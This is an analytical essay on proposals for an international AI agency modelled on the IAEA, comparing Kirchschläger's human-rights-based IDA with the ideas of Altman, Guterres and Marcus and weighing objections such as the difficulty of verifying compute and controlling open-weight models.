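# Peter G. Kirchschläger's proposed UN agency for AI (the IDA) compared with other calls for an "IAEA for AI"

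## What Kirchschläger proposes and the nuclear agency he takes as a model

The International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA) is a proposed United Nations body that would supervise artificial intelligence worldwide and decide which AI systems may go on sale. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The idea of an "IAEA for AI" drew wide attention in 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke in favour of one. The IDA proposal goes back to a 2021 book.

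Peter G. Kirchschläger, who devised the IDA, is professor of ethics and director of the Institute of Social Ethics at the University of Lucerne, Switzerland, and a visiting professor at ETH Zurich. Human rights are the core of his ethics, and the IDA would use them as its standard too.

### How the IAEA works

The IAEA was established in July 1957, when its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology, for instance by helping states with radiotherapy and reactor safety, and it verifies that the material and equipment it oversees are not used for military purposes. It does so through safeguards, a system of accounting, reporting and inspection. People who call for an IAEA for AI usually have this verification role in mind.

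For most states, safeguards rest on a second treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise in it not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each then signs its own agreement with the IAEA, and the routine runs like this:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and hands over design information on the facilities that hold it.
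2. The state keeps accounts for each facility and reports every change. At intervals the operator measures the stock, and the IAEA checks the balance: opening stock plus additions, minus removals, minus closing stock. The remainder is "material unaccounted for" and should be zero within measurement error. For plutonium, the agency counts eight kilograms as the amount from which someone might make a bomb.
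3. Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with what is there. They count and weigh items and take samples, and between visits they rely on seals and cameras.
4. If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who takes it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to put things right.
5. The Board reports non-compliance to all members, to the UN General Assembly and to the Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every state, and each of its five permanent members can veto them.

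IAEA safeguards depend on each state's consent. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and the IAEA applies safeguards only to particular facilities there. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises voluntarily open selected sites to inspection. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty days later. After it emerged in 1991 how much of its nuclear programme Iraq had hidden, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but it applies only to states that agree to it.

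### Data-based systems and human rights

Kirchschläger thinks "artificial intelligence" is the wrong name and prefers "data-based systems", because the technology collects and evaluates data and uses them to predict and decide. He set out this alternative in his book *Digital Transformation and Ethics* (2021) and defended it again in *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA* (2024), an article in the journal *Philosophies*. He argues that machines imitate a few cognitive capacities and lack the rest. Engineers can train a care robot to cry when the patient cries, and they could just as easily train it to slap the patient. A self-driving car might give itself the rule of reaching its destination as fast as possible without being able to recognize that harming people on the way is wrong.

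The name "data-based systems" reflects the view that if machines have no moral capability, only humans are responsible for what machines do. One can accept that view and still say "AI", and the agency's design doesn't depend on the philosophy of mind. But the name does affect the agency's scope, because social-media feeds, photo apps and banks' credit-scoring programs are all data-based systems. Kirchschläger sets no threshold of size, capability or compute (the computing power that goes into a model) below which a system would fall outside the IDA's remit.

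His standard for all of them is human rights-based data-based systems (HRBDS). It requires respect for human rights at every stage of a system's life: design, development, production, distribution and use, including the decision not to use a system at all. The University of Lucerne's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a notice on his policy work, also includes the extraction of raw materials. Under this standard, no benefit can justify a violation. Human rights are also inalienable, which for Kirchschläger means that people cannot sell their privacy even if they want to. In his example, a videoconferencing provider that collects and sells its users' data fails the standard, whatever the users agreed to.

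He prefers this to the risk-based approach of the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter duties on more dangerous systems. He argues that one can identify a rights violation precisely, both before and after it happens, whereas "risk" leaves room for interpretation, especially when the company selling the product also assesses its risk. His point about self-assessment is good, but his claim of precision is weaker, because somebody has to weigh privacy against free expression when they conflict. Kirchschläger answers that rights are indivisible and that each must be realised as fully as the others allow. This gives officials a general aim but no test for deciding a particular case.

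### Three questions, and two models he rejects

Why a new agency at all? In *Securing a Future for Humanity and the Planet in Times of “AI”* (2025), an article in the Slovenian theological quarterly *Bogoslovni vestnik*, Kirchschläger puts three questions to the steps that the UN has taken so far, among them the General Assembly's AI resolution of March 2024 and the Pact for the Future of that September:

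- Can anyone concretely stop state actions or business practices that violate human rights because of these steps?
- Do multinational technology companies need to change anything about such practices?
- Can anyone hold states or companies to account on this basis?

He answers no each time. He then asks the same questions of three "generations" of governance. The "sermons" are declarations and ethical guidelines, which are not binding. The "locals" are laws such as the EU's AI Act and its Chinese and American counterparts, which apply only within their own jurisdictions. The "international players" are proposals for global bodies modelled on existing ones. He answers no for all three generations too, which seems too harsh on the "locals". The AI Act bans social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and allows fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, so within the EU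 the answer to all three questions is at least a partial yes. His complaint that such laws are regional while the technology is global still holds.

One of the two models already under discussion for a global body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has supplied governments with scientific findings since 1988. Kirchschläger rejects it because it has no legal authority or means of enforcement, and he quotes Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who warned against repeating the long wait on climate change. The objection is sound if the aim is to stop products, but it does not apply to a panel whose job is to establish facts that a regulator could use.

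The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air transport and audits states' compliance, comes closer to what he wants, but he doubts that a self-contained industry like aviation can be compared with a technology that affects every sector. Nuclear power is a fairly self-contained industry too, and he does not explain why this counts against ICAO but not against the IAEA. In the *Philosophies* article he even cites American aviation rules as proof that precise, strictly enforced regulation helps an industry grow. He prefers the IAEA because of enforcement, calling it an institution "with teeth", though the strongest enforcement powers belong to the Security Council.

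### The design of the IDA

In the 2021 book Kirchschläger gave the agency about three pages out of more than 500 and abbreviated its name to DSA, though he had already drawn up 30 principles for it. He published the full proposal in 2024, in the *Philosophies* article and, in nearly the same words, in *The 30 IDA-Principles*, the appendix to his shorter comment in the journal *Data & Policy*. That year he and Shamira Ahmed, who directs the Data Economy Policy Hub in Cape Town, also wrote a brief, *Governing Global Existential AI Risks*, for the think tanks that advise the G20. In it they rated the potential dangers of data-based systems above those of nuclear weapons.

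By 2025 he had condensed the agency's work into three functions:

1. It runs a market-approval process, so that systems that violate human rights never reach the market.
2. It monitors and enforces respect for human rights in the use of data-based systems.
3. It fosters technical cooperation between countries, so that humanity gets the benefits faster.

He also expects market approval to influence development, since firms will not develop what they know the agency will refuse. His recurring example is an app that sexualises pictures of children, for which he cites 2022 press reports on the photo editor Lensa. Most of his worries, like this one, concern ordinary products already on sale.

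In *Steps Towards “Responsible” and Human-Centered “AI”* (2026), written for the *Swiss Journal of Business*, he explicitly extended market approval to "frontier models", the most capable AI models of the day. The article lists the IDA's second function as "monitoring", without "enforcing", but this is weak evidence of a change because he still wants the IDA to enforce global rules in the same article. The more important omission is that neither the 2025 nor the 2026 list of functions mentions fines or a power over research. He cites the 2024 articles in both publications without withdrawing anything, so the 2024 blueprint remains the fullest account of what the IDA could do.

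Under Kirchschläger's proposal, the IDA could permit or prohibit research and development projects. Applicants would file online before starting, software would check the project against the principles, and a human would make the final decision. The agency could examine design, production and deployment, ask for operating records and demand reports. It could also send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose occupation involves data-based systems.

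If a state or company failed to correct a violation within a reasonable time, the IDA could suspend its assistance and membership rights. It could also impose a fine, set as a percentage of a state's annual budget or a company's pre-tax profit. Finally, it could call for the system to be disconnected and deactivated, which Kirchschläger believes is always technically possible, but someone else would have to do it. Kirchschläger doesn't specify percentages for the fines, and a company making a loss would pay nothing. The EU avoids this problem by basing its fines on turnover.

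The UN General Assembly would elect the IDA's Director General, the Board that sets strategy, the enforcement committees that examine compliance and the advisory groups that counsel states and companies. The Director General would choose the secretariat, with the Board's confirmation, and would appoint inspectors together with the relevant enforcement committee. A Tripartite Council, with one representative each for states, business and civil society, would have an advisory role, and a UN Council would connect the agency to the rest of the UN system. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology and appoints the Director General with the approval of the member states' General Conference. The countries that build the leading AI models would have no guaranteed role in running the IDA, because every state has one vote in the General Assembly.

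The agency would judge systems against the 30 principles. Some, such as transparency, explainability and auditability, are familiar from other codes. Others ban lethal automated weapons, social scoring, systems that support dictatorships, and "super-data-based systems" along with any work that leads towards them. Every system must have an "emergency button" and an "ethics-black-box" that lets people reconstruct its decisions. Even users must have basic expertise in applied ethics.

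The ninth principle, that systems must be predictable, may be the most demanding. Kirchschläger says designers must build self-learning systems with "full predictability", which no developer of a large language model can promise. The 28th principle makes all the others indivisible, so a system that fails one cannot make up for it by doing well on another. Read literally, the principles would keep every current frontier model off the market. Kirchschläger does not draw that conclusion, and an agency would probably interpret "predictability" more loosely in practice.

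The proposal is also unclear about who approves AI systems and research projects. The 15th and 16th principles give these decisions to national authorities, while the list of the IDA's own rights gives them to the IDA. Kirchschläger writes that the agency would partner with national regulators and support them, which suggests two tiers, but he does not settle which tier prevails when a national authority approves something and the IDA rejects it.

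### Where the IDA goes beyond the IAEA

| Power | IAEA | IDA |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | States only | States, companies and other non-state actors that ratify its statute |
| Research | No general power to forbid it; can approve facility designs in projects it assists | Permits or prohibits projects |
| Market access | None; national regulators license reactors | Approves or refuses systems |
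| Inspection | Safeguarded material and sites, within the limits of each agreement | All places and data, and everyone who works with data-based systems |
| Shutdown | Can suspend its assistance and ask for the return of what it supplied | Can suspend its assistance and call for disconnection and deactivation |
| Fines | None | A share of a state's budget or a company's pre-tax profit |
| Referral | General Assembly and Security Council | General Assembly and Security Council |
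| New treaties | States negotiate them under its auspices | States develop them under its auspices; the IDA can start the process and, in an emergency, take charge of it |

Kirchschläger's blueprint closely resembles the IAEA's Statute because he took much of the text from it. Both contain the phrase about access "at all times to all places and data." However, the Statute lets inspectors question people who deal with materials, equipment or facilities under safeguards, while the blueprint extends this to anyone who deals with data-based systems at work, which now includes people in a large part of the world's offices. The IAEA's agreements under the NPT narrow the Statute's wording further by confining routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities. Kirchschläger adopted the broad wording without the limits that made it acceptable to states.

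He also kept the clause under which the agency applies safeguards at a state's request, and added that a non-state actor may request them too. In the IAEA's Statute, that clause reflects the consent on which the whole system depends. It looks out of place next to a power to prohibit research. If the IDA binds only those who ratify its statute, a company could avoid approval by staying out, unless the states where it sells required approval under their own law. The blueprint has no rule for companies that stay out.

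On research, Kirchschläger overstates the support that the nuclear precedent gives his proposal. In the *Philosophies* article he writes that the IAEA resolutely enforces the strict regulation of nuclear research. However, governments license their own laboratories and research reactors. The IAEA verifies what happens to the nuclear material in them, but physicists do not need its permission to work on a new reactor concept.

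Kirchschläger explicitly models the IDA's licensing powers on the approval of medicines. A drug company must show a regulator that its product is safe and effective before selling it, and he wants the same sequence for data-based systems. This comparison fits the IDA's first function much better than the nuclear one does. But medicines regulators are national or, in the EU, regional. The World Health Organization vets some medicines for purchase by UN agencies, but no worldwide body decides whether a drug may go on sale. The IDA would therefore hold a power over software that states have not given any global agency even for medicines. Medicines regulators also work from clinical trials with endpoints fixed in advance. Kirchschläger has not yet specified what evidence applicants to the IDA would have to provide or how long the agency could take to decide.

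## How the IDA differs from the agencies proposed by Altman, Guterres and Marcus

The best-known calls for an IAEA for AI came within a few months of one another in 2023. In April Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called for an international agency in *The Economist*. In May Altman told Marcus privately that he supported the idea, then said so to the US Senate. By June Altman had joined a meeting of Guterres's senior managers, and reporters were asking Guterres about OpenAI's proposal. All three men cited the IAEA, but they had quite different institutions in mind, and each differed from Kirchschläger's IDA.

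### Marcus and Reuel's non-profit

In *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, Marcus and Reuel (2023) called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" International Agency for AI, supported by governments, large technology companies, academia and the public. They gave modest examples of its work. Nobody can ensure that a chatbot is unbiased when an employer gives it a candidate's whole file and asks for a decision, so the agency would develop a policy for such uses and tools to audit them. It would begin its work on misinformation by measuring how much there is, how fast it is growing and how much AI contributes. It would also keep experts on call for sudden developments, such as the programs that appeared in spring 2023 and let amateurs chain several AI systems together.

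The IAEA is only one of the models for the agency that Marcus and Reuel proposed. The agency's name follows the IAEA's, and its mission, "safe, secure and peaceful AI technologies", adapts the essay's description of the IAEA's purpose. But Marcus and Reuel also offered ICAO, the aviation body, as a softer precedent in which countries make their own laws and take advice from a global agency, and they did not choose between the two. They also wanted independent funding for technical tools that companies might not find profitable to develop, which is closer to CERN, the European physics laboratory, than to a nuclear inspectorate. In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) recalled that he had proposed a "CERN for AI" as early as 2017.

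TED's summary of Marcus's April talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), describes a non-profit that would "regulate" the technology, though the essay gives the agency no power to do so. When Senator Dick Durbin asked how an international body could get authority over everyone involved in AI, Marcus replied that this was "probably over my pay grade", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. He argued that companies might accept such a body because models are expensive to train and no firm wants to train 190 of them to suit 190 sets of national rules.

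Marcus did want binding controls, but he expected governments to impose them. At the same hearing, he was asked what he would do if he were king for a day. His first wish was a safety review before wide deployment, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines. His second was a monitoring agency that could recall systems, as *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* records. That June, in *Controlling AI*, he asked governments for an approval process covering any AI that companies deploy at large scale, and for independent audits after release.

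Marcus's proposal is closer to the IDA's market approval than anything Altman or Guterres proposed, and both Marcus and Kirchschläger argued from the example of medicines. But Marcus would have developers show that a system's benefits outweigh its risks, as drug companies do, whereas Kirchschläger would not allow that calculation when the system violates a human right. Medicines regulators approve drugs that harm some patients, so the comparison with medicines supports Marcus's test better than Kirchschläger's.

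*Controlling AI* also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to shut out competitors. Marcus thought Altman was at least partly sincere, but he wanted scientists, ethicists and civil society involved. The same concern applies to the agency he proposed with Reuel, since they asked for "guidance and buy-in" from large technology companies and did not explain how the agency would stay neutral while depending on them.

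### OpenAI's authority for superintelligence

Altman made two proposals in May 2023. The first, made to the Senate, was a national scheme in which the US government might license and test AI models "above a threshold of capabilities", both when companies develop them and when they release them. Then, after Marcus had spoken, he said that the United States should act first but that "we do need something global", and cited the IAEA as proof that it was possible. He admitted that the idea sounded naive, but argued that the US could set standards that other countries would need to join, because few suppliers make the necessary chips and the US has power over these companies.

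Six days later, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They defined superintelligence as future AI dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They proposed an international authority to oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards, restrict their deployment and set required levels of security. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies could voluntarily adopt some of the rules first, and individual countries could then enact them.

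The founders said the authority should concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or future, and leave matters such as "defining what an AI should be allowed to say" to individual countries. They also said companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. They thought the risks of 2023's AI systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies.

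Kirchschläger starts from the opposite judgement, that ordinary internet technologies already do unacceptable harm. OpenAI's boundary was convenient for OpenAI because it exempted everything the company sold at the time. But one can also reasonably defend it, because an inspectorate that has to examine every photo app may have little attention left for the few projects that could cause a catastrophe.

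Altman raised the idea again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", able to respond quickly to changing circumstances (AFP, *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation*, 2026). He gave the example of a freely available biological model that helps someone create a new pathogen. He also warned against centralising the technology in one company or country.

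In May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told reporters that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). The body could resemble the IAEA. The full version of the story, reprinted by Claims Journal, adds that it could be built by connecting the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other countries are setting up. Lehane also wanted the US to require government evaluation of the most advanced models.

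Then in September OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global standards for frontier and self-improving AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. Altman also called for global standards at the UN Security Council, where he said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

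These statements put less emphasis on an authority that restricts deployment and more on coordination and common standards, though they do not withdraw the 2023 proposal. A network of national institutes could start sooner than a treaty organisation, but it would have no right to inspect anything abroad unless governments granted one. An American-led body would also differ greatly from the IDA, whose leaders the UN General Assembly would elect.

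### Guterres's UN entity

Guterres first backed the idea on 12 June 2023, when a reporter at his presentation of a policy brief on online disinformation asked whether the UN should convene governments on AI. *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* quotes him as saying that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. Pressed for details, he said that "only Member States can create it", not the UN Secretariat. He liked the IAEA for its solid base of knowledge and because, "even if limited, it has some regulatory functions", whereas Kirchschläger admires it for its enforcement powers.

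At the same briefing, Guterres said that detailed rules set today would probably be out of date tomorrow because the field moves so fast. He wanted binding international law for a few red lines, above all a ban on weapons that kill without human control. He favored codes of conduct and other soft law for much of the rest, whereas Kirchschläger wants binding rules throughout.

Five weeks later, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, Guterres welcomed calls "from some Member States" for a new UN entity (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC (the climate panel) as possible models. The entity would help countries gain the benefits of AI, reduce existing and potential risks, "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance", and lend expertise to governments that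 lack it. He left the choice among these very different models open and announced an advisory board that would report on the options by the end of the year.

Guterres's concerns are still closer to Kirchschläger's than OpenAI's are. He wanted the body inside the UN, and he warned in June that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology already does to human rights and privacy. Of his three models, the UN has so far followed the IPCC most closely. According to the think tank Brookings, the UN held the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in summer 2026, and an independent scientific panel supplied its first report for the session. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a company or refuse to approve a product.

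### The four proposals side by side

The table uses Kirchschläger's 2024 blueprint for the IDA and the 2023 texts for the others.

| | IDA | OpenAI | Guterres | Marcus and Reuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All data-based systems | Superintelligence projects | AI in general | AI in general, with chatbots and AI agents as the main examples |
| Harm addressed | Violations of human rights | Existential risk | Existing and potential risks, including threats to peace | Bias, misinformation and loss of control, in the short and long term |
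| Powers | Permits research, approves products, inspects, fines | Inspects, requires audits, tests, restricts deployment | Administers the monitoring that states agree on | Convenes experts, builds tools, advises |
| Trigger | An application before research or sale | A threshold of capability or compute | None specified | None specified |
| Legal form | UN agency with its own statute | "International authority", otherwise open | UN entity that member states create | Global non-profit |
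| Place of companies | Apply for approval, may ratify the statute, have a voice on an advisory council | Submit to oversight, after a voluntary start | Work with states, scientists and civil society | Help to guide and support the agency |

Guterres and Marcus could leave open when their agencies would act because neither proposed giving his agency the power to stop anything. OpenAI and Kirchschläger did propose that power, so each had to decide when it would apply.

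### An app that sexualises children's images

Kirchschläger's example shows the IDA at its strongest. A company would have to apply to the IDA before selling an app, the IDA would find that the app violates children's rights, and the app would never reach the market.

The real case, Lensa, would be harder for the IDA to judge. In one of the press reports that Kirchschläger cites, a user described how the app had generated nude pictures from her childhood photos. Lensa was selling stylised portraits, so an official who read only a description of the product might have found nothing wrong with it. The IDA would have to test what the app does with a picture of a child, and repeat the test after every significant update. If it missed the problem, it would have to catch it through its second function, monitoring. It is also somewhat unclear who would refuse approval. The summary of Kirchschläger's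 2024 Project Syndicate commentary, *AI Needs UN Oversight*, gives the agency authority to "help determine" market approval, which is weaker than deciding it.

The authority OpenAI proposed would not regulate the app, which falls far below any threshold for superintelligence and threatens children but not humanity's survival. The American licences that Altman suggested to the Senate would not have covered it either, because they too would have applied only above a capability threshold. Countries would have to deal with the company through their own criminal law and consumer regulators.

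Guterres would count the app as an existing harm and a human rights problem, so his entity could consider it. The entity might help a government without technical staff investigate the app. It could remove the app from the market only if states first agreed on a mechanism for doing so, and Guterres proposed none.

Marcus and Reuel's agency could develop software that detects such images and advise lawmakers on penalties, but it could not block the app. The government approval process that Marcus separately wanted might block it, but only if the AI was deployed "at large scale". Lensa had enough users to qualify on most readings of that phrase, but an app with a few thousand users probably would not, even though it could do serious harm to the children whose pictures its customers upload.

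### The training of a new frontier model

If a company planned to train a model more capable than any before it, the project would be close to the case for which OpenAI designed its proposed authority, provided it passed the threshold. OpenAI never gave a figure for that threshold. In 2023 it placed all existing systems below it, and its September 2026 request for standards on "frontier" AI seems to cover systems less capable than superintelligence.

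The choice of measure also affects when inspectors can act. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so inspectors could check the plan in advance. A model's danger comes from its capability, but nobody can measure that until training is well under way. Once the authority had jurisdiction, it could examine the model, order tests, limit its release and require protection against theft, but its listed powers do not include forbidding training. However, the founders also suggested that governments could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to cap the yearly growth in frontier capability, which would amount to a limit on training.

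The 2024 version of the IDA is much stronger than the later ones against the danger that most worried OpenAI's founders. Under the 2024 blueprint, the company would apply before starting, and the agency could prohibit the project. The principles on predictability and "super-data-based systems" would give it ample grounds to do so. The 2025 and 2026 lists of functions put the main check later, at market approval. A company that trained a model and used it only for its own research would then have no product to submit. The IDA might still reach the model through monitoring, but only after it had been trained.

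Guterres's entity could watch the training if states agreed to let it. He expected this to be difficult. He told the Security Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world leaving very little trace, and that private companies lead the field to an unusual degree. Marcus and Reuel's agency could quickly assemble researchers to assess the new model and advise governments, but the company would not need its permission. Marcus's proposed safety review would also come after training, before wide deployment.

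### Whether Altman and Guterres called for the IDA

Kirchschläger counts both men among the IDA's supporters. In his 2025 article he writes that people from technology companies, among them Altman at the World Economic Forum in 2024, "have called for IDA". He cites an article in the Italian newspaper *La Repubblica* whose headline quotes Altman as saying that the world needs an agency like the one for atomic energy, which is consistent with what OpenAI had proposed the year before. But Altman does not name the IDA in the 2023 post, in his reply to Marcus at the Senate or in the Delhi remarks that AFP quoted.

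The two agencies are too different for the phrase to serve as shorthand for "an agency of this kind". Altman endorsed international oversight of the most powerful systems. In the 2023 post, he and his co-founders argued against licences and audits for systems below the threshold, which include nearly all the products that the IDA would have to approve. Altman's published position on the IDA's first function is therefore closer to opposition than to support.

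Kirchschläger's claim about Guterres is better founded, though still misleading. He quotes Guterres's June 2023 remark fairly, but then writes that Guterres called in the Security Council for a new UN body like an "International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA". The quotation marks suggest that Guterres used the name, but he did not use it in that speech or in his June answers about an agency. In June, Guterres favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA. In the Security Council in July, he welcomed other people's calls for a UN entity based on any of three models, including ICAO and the IPCC, both of which Kirchschläger rejects as models.

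His university, the University of Lucerne, repeated the claims in *Pope Francis, the Dalai Lama and Sam Altman agree on “AI”* (2025), a notice about a newspaper article, where it wrote that Kirchschläger "receives support" from Guterres for the creation of the IDA. Kirchschläger could accurately say that Altman and Guterres have each spoken in favour of an international AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but neither endorsed a worldwide approval process for AI products.

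## Objections to the nuclear analogy and how far they apply to the IDA

As of December 2026, no scholar seems to have published a criticism of the IDA by name. Reviews of Kirchschläger's 2021 book would have been a natural place for one. Das (2021), in *Digital Transformation and Ethics in the Context of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, went through the book chapter by chapter without mentioning the agency, and the only fault he found was the lack of an index. Another reviewer, Darius Meier, was a doctoral student at Kirchschläger's own institute, according to the University of Lucerne's *“Aufbruch”: High time for ethical baselines for robots & co.*

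Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists more than a dozen earlier contributions to the debate but none by Kirchschläger. Kirchschläger (2024), in *Securing a peaceful, sustainable, and humane future*, in turn does not cite Ian Stewart, Yasmin Afina or Patricia Lewis, all of whom criticised the nuclear analogy in 2023. These critics were writing about OpenAI's proposal or the analogy in general, so any conclusion about the IDA must be inferred from their arguments.

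### No uranium to count

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, argued that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI because AI is essentially software, whereas IAEA inspectors can measure physical materials. Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so controlling the materials means controlling the weapons, and tiny traces can expose secret work. Training AI may take a supercomputer, but companies increasingly design the resulting models for mass use, and open-source models are especially hard to contain. Stewart seems to have made the same point a few weeks earlier. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, apparently a summary of his article, lists AI's intangible nature as one way it differs from nuclear technology.

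Defenders of the analogy answer that chips can be controlled as uranium is. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, grants that a trained model is intangible but points out that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of hardware and electricity. He also counts only one to three manufacturers at many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each dual-use good on the nuclear exporters' control list.

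Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* makes a looser version of the argument. He compares one TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips) and one ASML (the Dutch company that builds its machines) with nine nuclear powers. Belfield's figures are better evidence, because Brundage is comparing chip-industry suppliers with owners of nuclear weapons. The inspectors Brundage proposes would know where the biggest data centres are, check that no chips go missing, and audit the AI systems there against safety and security standards.

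In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn doubt that anyone can control chips tightly enough. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling to China, expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually, and note that better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Belfield had already conceded that significant algorithmic improvements would make his scenarios much less compelling.

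A threshold based on training compute can miss models that advance the frontier. Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below that level but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025). Yet Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were still below it, including some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

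A rough calculation shows how accurately inspectors would have to count AI chips. Analysts measure AI hardware in units of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the world had the equivalent of 16 million H100s operating at the end of 2025, so an inventory with an error of one percent could hide enough chips for five such runs. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model also falls whenever training methods improve, whereas the IAEA can keep using eight kilograms as its measure for plutonium because the physics of a bomb does not change.

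Chips are still the best substitute for uranium that anyone has suggested. Thirty thousand of them in one place are hard to conceal because they need a large building and about 40 megawatts of power, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Inspectors could also measure something other than the total compute used for each model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses, with an independent auditor checking the figures. Kaplan discusses limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss tracks capability more directly than compute does, but it leaves out whatever the model learns in later stages, and an inspector could measure it only with the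 developer's cooperation.

This defence helps OpenAI's proposed authority much more than it helps the IDA. Kirchschläger's list of the agency's powers includes no register of chips, though the IDA could add one for frontier models. Most of the systems in its remit, such as photo apps and credit-scoring programs, can run on ordinary commercial servers, so the IDA would learn almost nothing about them by counting advanced chips.

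### Power, connection and traces

Kirchschläger does not answer these critics directly. But in their 2024 brief for the G20's think-tank network, T20 Brasil, he and Ahmed concede that AI and nuclear technology "differ significantly" in the threat they pose, their scope and impact, their technical complexity and the regulatory problems they raise. They also accept that nuclear technology involves physical assets, while data-based systems operate in an intangible realm of data and algorithms. But they write that these characteristics "allow IDA to monitor" the systems and to intervene.

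The brief does not explain how. It lists data management, safety, regulatory compliance, cybersecurity, and legal and ethical considerations as features that AI and nuclear technology have in common. Hospitals and banks also share all of these with nuclear power stations, so the list does little to explain it either.

Kirchschläger gives a fuller argument in *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA* and repeats it in his 2026 article. He names three features that he thinks make AI easier to control than nuclear technology:

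- Every system needs power, so someone can stop it by cutting the supply.
- Every system depends on a flow of data, so someone can stop it by disconnecting it.
- Every system leaves data traces while operating, so investigators can identify who is responsible.

This is mostly right for a service that a company runs on its own servers. If the IDA found that a photo app was sexualising pictures of children, a government could order the hosting company to disconnect it, and the server logs might show who had used it and how. Nuclear inspectors have no comparable way to disable a stockpile of plutonium.

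The argument is weak for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. In November 2026 Willison posted about running one, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. Such a model needs power, but nobody can cut the supply to every laptop that might hold a copy. Once downloaded, it can work without the internet, so Kirchschläger's claim about connection fails unless "data flow" includes traffic inside one machine. The traces stay on the user's computer, where the user can delete them. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here, because particles from uranium enrichment are much harder to remove.

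In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The strongest open-weight models generally need more than a laptop to run, so an agency might find the larger installations. But if the IDA disconnected a closed model because it was good at breaking into computers, people might be able to download a similar one about half a year later.

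The IDA's control over open-weight models would depend on approval before release. The agency could refuse permission to publish the weights, but once they had spread, calling for disconnection would have little effect. It is also unclear whether a free download counts as access to a market, and a developer in a country outside the agency could publish the weights without its approval.

### A technology with many uses and private owners

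Horowitz and Kahn's main objection is that AI has a much wider range of uses than nuclear technology. They argue that the bomb dominates nuclear politics and that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every sector and is not in itself a weapon. Existing institutions already oversee most of AI's uses, from consumer products and bank loans to weapons testing, and Horowitz and Kahn would rather update these institutions than build a new framework. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only when its members control something that others can't get elsewhere.

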